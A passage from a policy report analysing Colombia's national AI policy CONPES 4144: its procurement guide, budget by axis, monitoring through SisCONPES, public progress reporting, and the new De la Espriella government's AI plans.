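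The health ministry has two actions on health data due by 2028. One would reduce treatment costs by using AI to predict and prevent disease, with priority for chronic illnesses and those that cause the most deaths. The other would improve the distribution of medicines, especially in rural and poor areas. Both depend on hospitals recording and exchanging usable data. Places with the weakest health services probably also have the weakest records, so a prediction tool could work worst for the people the ministry wants to reach first.

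### Buying AI: from the order to a draft guide

CONPES asked Colombia Compra Eficiente, the national procurement agency, to write and publicise legal guidelines for public bodies that buy technology containing AI. The agency had from 2025 to the end of 2026 to do this, with support from MinTIC and the DNP.

In July 2026 the agency presented a diagnosis. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues compared procurement rules in Colombia with those of the European Union, Britain and several Latin American countries, and looked for AI components in Colombian state contracts from 2020 to 2024. They searched for data mining and expert systems as well as machine learning and chatbots, so their results probably include much software that few buyers would call AI.

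They accurately described the study as an input for the guidelines, but they also presented it, inaccurately, as compliance with the council's order. Colombia Compra Eficiente's *Boletín 03* (2026), which announced the study, listed the lack of specific legal guidelines among the problems still to be solved.

Bonilla Prieto and colleagues also appear to misread a figure from CONPES 4144. They cite the policy for the claim that only about 40% of public procurement by value goes through electronic platforms. According to the policy, 406 public bodies, which account for 40% of procurement by value, had received training in electronic procurement.

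The draft guide appeared in late November. El Espectador's *Gobierno busca integrar la IA a la contratación estatal* (2026) described it as a guide for AI to operate in contracting processes. By that description, it would cover the use of AI in contracting, such as an official asking a chatbot to compare bids, rather than the subject the council set, which was the purchase of AI, such as a hospital buying a diagnostic system.

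The draft government procurement guide for AI would require permanent human supervision, a classification of systems by how critical they are, and controls on data, according to Semana's *Así es como el gobierno utilizará la IA para facilitar las contrataciones* (2026). It also includes a bank of model contract clauses, which should be the most useful part for a small town hall without specialist lawyers. A 2025 directive from the inspector general and the ombudsman already requires specific clauses in contracts that involve algorithmic systems, so officials need a text they can copy. Colombia has no AI law or special procedure for buying AI, so the agency that drafted the guide drew on existing laws, court rulings and policies, including CONPES 4144.

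The draft is very probably the product that the council ordered, with rules on everyday use added, but the action was not yet complete. Pulzo's *Colombia propone guía para regular el uso de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that public bodies, academics and citizens could comment until 10 December. That left the agency three weeks to consider the comments, issue the final text and publicise it before the deadline. The agency wrote its diagnosis under Petro and published the draft under De la Espriella, so the work has continued despite the change of government.

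### What companies and officials said in November 2025

On 26 November 2025 the Universidad Externado de Colombia and the DNP held a public meeting on AI adoption. Morales Torres's *Comunidad de Buenas Prácticas Regulatorias 2025* (2025) summarises the speakers' remarks. The business associations spent much of their time discussing a possible AI law, but some of their remarks are relevant to the policy's practical measures.

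Kriss Alvarez of BPrO, which represents more than 100 outsourcing companies, called the policy a coherent and viable roadmap. But in 2022 the government had abolished the presidential office for digital transformation, which coordinated ministries, and she considered that loss more serious than the lack of an AI law. Dapre, MinTIC, MinCiencias and the energy ministry split the computing work, which gives her concern about coordination some support.

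Claudio Galán of Fenalco, the retailers' federation, said many companies' AI pilots never get past the early stages. He wanted firms to start with a clear problem and train their own staff so they would depend less on suppliers. The DNP's action for companies could pay for that kind of training, but it is harder to help a firm change how it works than to help it try AI.

Carlos Lemoine of the Centro Nacional de Consultoría, a research firm, reported that 9.6% of Colombians used generative AI in 2023 and about one in four in 2025. Most of the policy's training measures had barely begun by then, so people were evidently adopting these tools without them. Use was still lower outside cities, among poorer people and among women, which suggests that public programmes would do more good by concentrating on these groups.

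The department of Cundinamarca uses an AI system called Reybot to read property deeds and calculate the registration tax, and an employee checks each result. Gilberto Hernández, an adviser to the department's finance office, said that processing a deed now took under three minutes instead of an hour and a half, with 95% fewer errors. He also reported 23.1 million dollars more in revenue than the year before, although receipts had been rising since 2012, so the system does not account for all of the increase. The department had included AI in its development plan, which gave it a legal basis for the contracts.

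Medellín's legal office took a cheaper route, using software the city already licensed to build an assistant that identifies obsolete local rules. Staff used the assistant to prepare two decrees. Pedro Madrid, who worked on the project, warned that Colombia lacked public servants able to supervise AI contracts. This shortage is a serious problem for the procurement guide, because requiring human supervision achieves little if the supervisor cannot judge the system. No action in axis 4 specifically trains these officials.

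Academics said little about the measures themselves. Sandra Ortiz, who directs the Externado's communications law department, hoped connectivity and digital transformation would stay on the agenda for the next national development plan. Estefanía Duque Rincón of the DNP, speaking for the government, endorsed the policy and agreed that many public bodies had to put their own data in order before they could do much with AI. Morales Torres records no government reply to Alvarez's complaint about coordination.

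## Budget, monitoring and delivery so far

The policy has an estimated cost of 479,273 million pesos, a little under 120 million US dollars at the exchange rate of early 2025. This averages 79,879 million pesos a year from 2025 to 2030. The average total cost per action is about 4,521 million pesos. The government's investment in AI in 2023 was nearly twice the policy's yearly average. The two figures may count different things, but the gap suggests that a good deal of state spending on AI falls outside the policy.

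### Where the money would go

CONPES gave a cost for each axis, but no breakdown by year or by responsible body:

| Axis | Cost (millions of pesos) | Share | Actions | Average per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and governance | 634 | 0.13% | 6 | 106 |
| Data and infrastructure | 284,148 | 59.3% | 30 | 9,472 |
| Research, development and innovation | 11,160 | 2.3% | 6 | 1,860 |
| Skills and digital talent | 18,522 | 3.9% | 14 | 1,323 |
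| Risk mitigation | 7,759 | 1.6% | 21 | 369 |
| Use and adoption | 157,050 | 32.8% | 29 | 5,416 |
| **Total** | **479,273** | **100%** | **106** | **4,521** |

Infrastructure and adoption account for 92% of the cost, and governance and risk together for less than 2%. These shares are weak evidence that the government cared little about oversight, because a few officials can write an ethics guide in some months, while a network needs cables, equipment and people to maintain it. The 634 million pesos for axis 1 may well be enough to design a governance model.

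The budget for axis 1 would not cover the running costs of a specialised AI agency. One professor estimated that such an agency would cost 14,000 million pesos a year, which is 22 times the total budget for axis 1. The budget is therefore consistent with a policy that plans oversight but does not create an authority to carry it out.

The low figure for the risk mitigation axis, about 1.9 million dollars for all 21 actions, is more worrying because some of them, such as retraining workers and monitoring AI security incidents in every public body, require more than writing documents. Either other budgets will pay for most of this work or little of it will be done.

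Even the largest item, Axis 2, is modest for what it has to cover. It provides about 69 million dollars for internet access, computing and data, far less than a single hyperscale data centre usually costs. Private companies would have to build such centres.

CONPES calculated the total budget by adding up each body's estimate of what it would need for its own actions. It did not explain whether the bodies counted staff and programmes they were already paying for, or whether they allowed for inflation. The share of new money may therefore differ widely from one ministry's figure to another's.

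All of the 479,273 million pesos is supposed to come from the national budget, within each sector's multi-year spending limits. Approval of the policy set no money aside, so the health ministry's AI projects, for example, have to compete every year with the rest of the health sector for funds under the same limit. The total is best read as what the bodies involved thought in early 2025 that they needed.

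### How the monitoring works

The Action and Monitoring Plan (PAS) is Annex A of the policy. The approved document contains only the annex's title, so readers of the main text cannot see the indicators or the yearly costs.

The chapter of formal recommendations lists only about 30 of the 106 actions. These belong to the DNP, MinTIC, MinCiencias, Dapre, and the education and labour ministries. The chapter does not name the health, energy and culture ministries or the SIC individually. Their actions are still commitments under the 2017 decree, but only the PAS would show how their completion is judged.

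Bodies report through SisCONPES, an online system that the DNP has run since 2016. Martínez Mejía, in *El Seguimiento de las Políticas Públicas en Colombia*, describes it from an internship in the DNP group that manages CONPES documents. Each half-yearly report goes through several checks:

1. The responsible body enters its progress on the action's indicator and the money it has spent, and its own planning office checks the entry.
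2. The ministry or department that heads the sector reviews it.
3. A technical directorate in the DNP examines its quality and consistency.
4. The DNP's CONPES group gives final approval.

A rejected report has to pass every stage again. After a second rejection, the reporting body must wait for the next half-yearly round to correct it. Only reports that pass all the checks are public and count towards the policy's progress.

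These rules protect the quality of the data but slow reporting somewhat. A ministry could finish an action and still show no progress for six months because the DNP had twice rejected its paperwork. The data could also overstate progress. If an action's indicator is the publication of a guide, the action will presumably count as complete once the guide is published, even if nobody uses it.

Martínez Mejía also found that bodies reported late, provided information of varying quality and applied different criteria. She called these findings exploratory, and they concern CONPES documents in general.

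The first reporting cut-off for CONPES 4144 was June 2025, and the last is 31 December 2030. The approved text announces eight half-yearly reports, which would cover only the period to the end of 2028, but the table below it lists twelve, the correct number for six years. The introduction dates the policy's term from 2024, a year before the council approved it, while the monitoring chapter starts in 2025. The approved version also still calls its list of actions a "preliminary" proposal. These errors don't change what the ministries have to do, but they suggest that nobody proofread the final text carefully.

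The figures also arrive some time after each cut-off. According to DANE's *Informe de Rendición de cuentas* (2026), the DNP opened the round for December 2025 on 12 March 2026. If the DNP follows the same schedule, the round for December 2026 will open around March 2027. The official status of actions due in 2026 may not be known before then, including the data trust and the instrument for hyperscale data centres.

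### Who answers for the whole

MinTIC and MinCiencias lead the policy. Dapre's governance model was to cover the policy's monitoring and evaluation, and CONPES asked the DNP to collect the progress reports and publish the results. The DNP's foresight strategy, due in 2025, also had to include mechanisms for coordinating and monitoring the policy.

Dapre and the DNP were thus both told to design monitoring for the same policy in the same year, when SisCONPES already existed. Dapre's evaluation could reasonably complement SisCONPES. The system records whether a body has done what it promised, while Dapre was to assess ethical impact and fundamental rights, which a count of finished actions cannot measure. It is less clear what the DNP's extra mechanisms would add.

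The larger weakness is that neither of the two leaders can give orders to other ministries. Only the president has authority over all the bodies involved. If the energy ministry falls behind, MinTIC can complain but cannot make it catch up, and the energy ministry reviews the reports from its own sector before the DNP sees them.

In March 2026 ESAP, the state's school of public administration, held a public talk on the policy. ESAP's leaflet summarizing the talk, *CONPES 4144* (2026), says in a single sentence that Colombia still had institutional gaps in coordinating the policy's implementation, but it does not identify them. The leaflet appeared more than two months after Dapre's deadline for the governance model, which was supposed to close those gaps.

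### Is there a public record of progress?

In August 2026 the columnist Harold Castilla Devoz wrote in Semana that CONPES 4144 had no public progress report and that Colombia had documents on AI but no policy (*Colombia tiene documentos sobre IA, lo que no tiene es una política*, 2026).

The first charge seems right in substance. Three cut-offs had passed by then, and no consolidated public account of the 106 actions has been found for any of them. The council had explicitly asked the DNP to publish this information, so not publishing it would be a failure to carry out the policy itself.

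Partial information is available. The Departamento Nacional de Planeación's *Informe de Gestión del Sector Planeación Nacional al Congreso de la República* has a section on CONPES 4144, but it was published in August 2025, only six months after the policy's approval. SisCONPES has a consultation module with statistics and graphs on the progress of approved documents. An overall percentage there would be useful, but on its own it would not show which ministry was late or how much it had spent.

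The clearest count of progress covers only the Agustín Codazzi Geographic Institute, the national mapping agency. Its two actions under CONPES 4144, less than 2% of the policy's total, were both still in progress, according to DANE. This does not indicate a delay, since the institute has until 2029 to evaluate AI for the land registry.

DANE reports that it and the mapping agency together had 43 open actions under 19 CONPES documents on various subjects. Of these, 28 were up to date, 13 (nearly a third) carried an alert and two were awaiting a decision on a request. The count does not separate the AI policy from the other documents, so it shows only that slippage is common.

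MinTIC's *Informe al congreso 2026* (2026) puts the ministry's progress at 86.95% in June 2026. This figure does not measure progress on CONPES 4144. It is the average for eleven targets in the Petro government's National Development Plan for 2022 to 2026, a separate instrument with its own indicators.

The average also somewhat overstates progress, because MinTIC does not always subtract the starting value. Colombia had 56.7 million fixed and mobile internet connections against a target of 71.4 million, which the ministry reports as 79% progress. But there were already 43 million connections at the start, so the country had achieved just under half of the planned increase. The ministry does subtract the starting value for its index of digital government, where progress was 66% for national bodies.

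Still, the figures show some of the conditions in which the AI policy has to work. People had completed 902,868 digital skills courses, above the target of 797,000. Progress on connectivity was much slower, especially in remote areas. A plan to connect indigenous territories in the Amazon was 30% complete, though it was due to be finished by the end of the year.

International rankings cannot replace a progress report either. A country can improve and still lose places because others improve faster, and the data behind a ranking are often a year or more old. Any change between Colombia's fifth place in the 2023 Latin American AI Index and its place in the 2026 edition would reflect private investment, older connectivity programmes and actions by Chile or Brazil, as well as CONPES 4144. Most of the policy's larger projects will not finish before 2027, so they could hardly have affected the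 2026 result.

### Documents without money?

Castilla Devoz's second criticism depends on his definition of a policy as something that both makes decisions and funds them. CONPES 4144 meets the first condition, since it gives named bodies particular tasks with deadlines, but it does not fund those tasks. However, no CONPES policy of this kind appropriates money by itself, so a strict reading of his definition would exclude all of them.

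His better argument is about the budgets that are supposed to supply the money. He wrote in Semana that the MinCiencias budget had gone from about 267,000 million pesos in 2025 to just over 120,000 million in the bill for 2026, a fall of about 55%. He used the figure from the bill even though the budget year was already in its eighth month when he published the column. It would be fairer to compare what Congress approved and what the ministry could actually spend. This report has not yet confirmed his figures against official accounts.

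If the budget figures are roughly correct, the research axis would still be possible after the cut. Axis 3 costs an average of 1,860 million pesos a year, about 1.5% of the smaller budget. But a ministry that has lost half its money will protect its existing scholarships and research grants first, and a new AI programme is easier to postpone. MinCiencias also has to lead the whole policy with fewer resources.

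Castilla Devoz also pointed to the state of the schools. DANE data show 21,343 school sites without internet and 5,450 without electricity. Dividing the entire cost of axis 4 among the sites without internet would give each about 870,000 pesos, or roughly 210 dollars. Other programmes pay for school connections, so this figure only illustrates scale, but it supports his view that schools lack the infrastructure that the plans for AI education depend on. He also complained that the education ministry had no binding guideline on using AI in class, although students and teachers were already using it without training.

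He said science funding had declined under several governments, so he did not blame one party, and that only an agreement that outlasted those governments would reverse the decline. His point fairly applies to this policy, which Petro's government approved and De la Espriella's has to deliver. De la Espriella's four-year term covers about two thirds of the policy's six years and eight of its twelve cut-offs.

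### The De la Espriella government

In his inaugural speech in August 2026, De la Espriella promised to prioritize education in AI, programming, data science and robotics, and said young Colombians should create technology instead of just consuming other people's. Castilla Devoz agreed with the direction but noted that the speech contained no figure, target or budget, although it was early to expect a budget.

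The first formal step came in September, when Decree 1373 put Vice-President José Manuel Restrepo in charge of modernising the state, attracting investment and promoting a strategy called Talento ColombIA, as reported in Pulzo's *Presidente De la Espriella asigna a José Manuel Restrepo funciones clave* (2026). The name plays on IA, the Spanish initials for artificial intelligence. The talent strategy could support axis 4 or become a parallel programme with its own priorities. The vice-president now joins SENA, MinTIC, and the education and labour ministries, which already share the work on skills.

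Later that month the president met David Vélez, the Colombian founder of the digital bank Nu, for more than three hours in Barranquilla. He then announced that Vélez would be his main AI adviser, without pay, and that Vélez's team would also help. Radio Santa Fe's *De La Espriella proyecta convertir a Colombia en el primer país* (2026) quotes the president's hope that Vélez would lead an AI "revolution" in Colombia. The government wants Colombia to be the first country in Latin America that is "native" in AI. Murcia (2026) reports in *David Vélez será asesor ad honorem del Gobierno para impulsar la IA* that one of the aims is a smaller, more efficient and more modern state.

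Vélez has built a large technology company, which few officials have done. But his appointment creates a conflict of interest, because Nu does business in Colombia and the rules on AI in lending would affect it. The government would need to keep him out of those decisions, or at least publish his advice on them. His role also overlaps with that of the expert council planned under axis 1, which could bring in several points of view, including those of people with no commercial interest in the policy.

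CONPES 4144 treats AI in government mainly as a way to improve services and decisions, whereas the new government connects it with shrinking the state. The two aims can go together, as in the tax office that checks deeds in minutes, but they lead to different choices about how to use the time saved. A ministry could move staff to other work or cut their jobs. If it cut jobs, the policy's strategy on job losses would apply to the government as an employer.

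De la Espriella also promised to make AI a "state policy" (*política de Estado*), which in Colombia usually means a commitment that survives changes of government. CONPES 4144 was already meant to do this, since its term runs past the end of two presidencies. The simplest way to keep the promise would be to carry out the existing policy and correct its weak points.

It is not confirmed that the government intends to do that. The September announcements could not repeal CONPES 4144 without a vote in the council. There is no confirmed report of such a vote, or of an addendum, so the policy most likely remains formally in force. The procurement agency's continued work on its guide also suggests this, though one agency's work does not commit the cabinet.

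The government will have to be more specific by early February 2027, because the Constitution requires it to send Congress a National Development Plan within six months of taking office. The plan includes a multi-year investment programme, in which Talento ColombIA and the unfinished actions of CONPES 4144 will have to compete for money.
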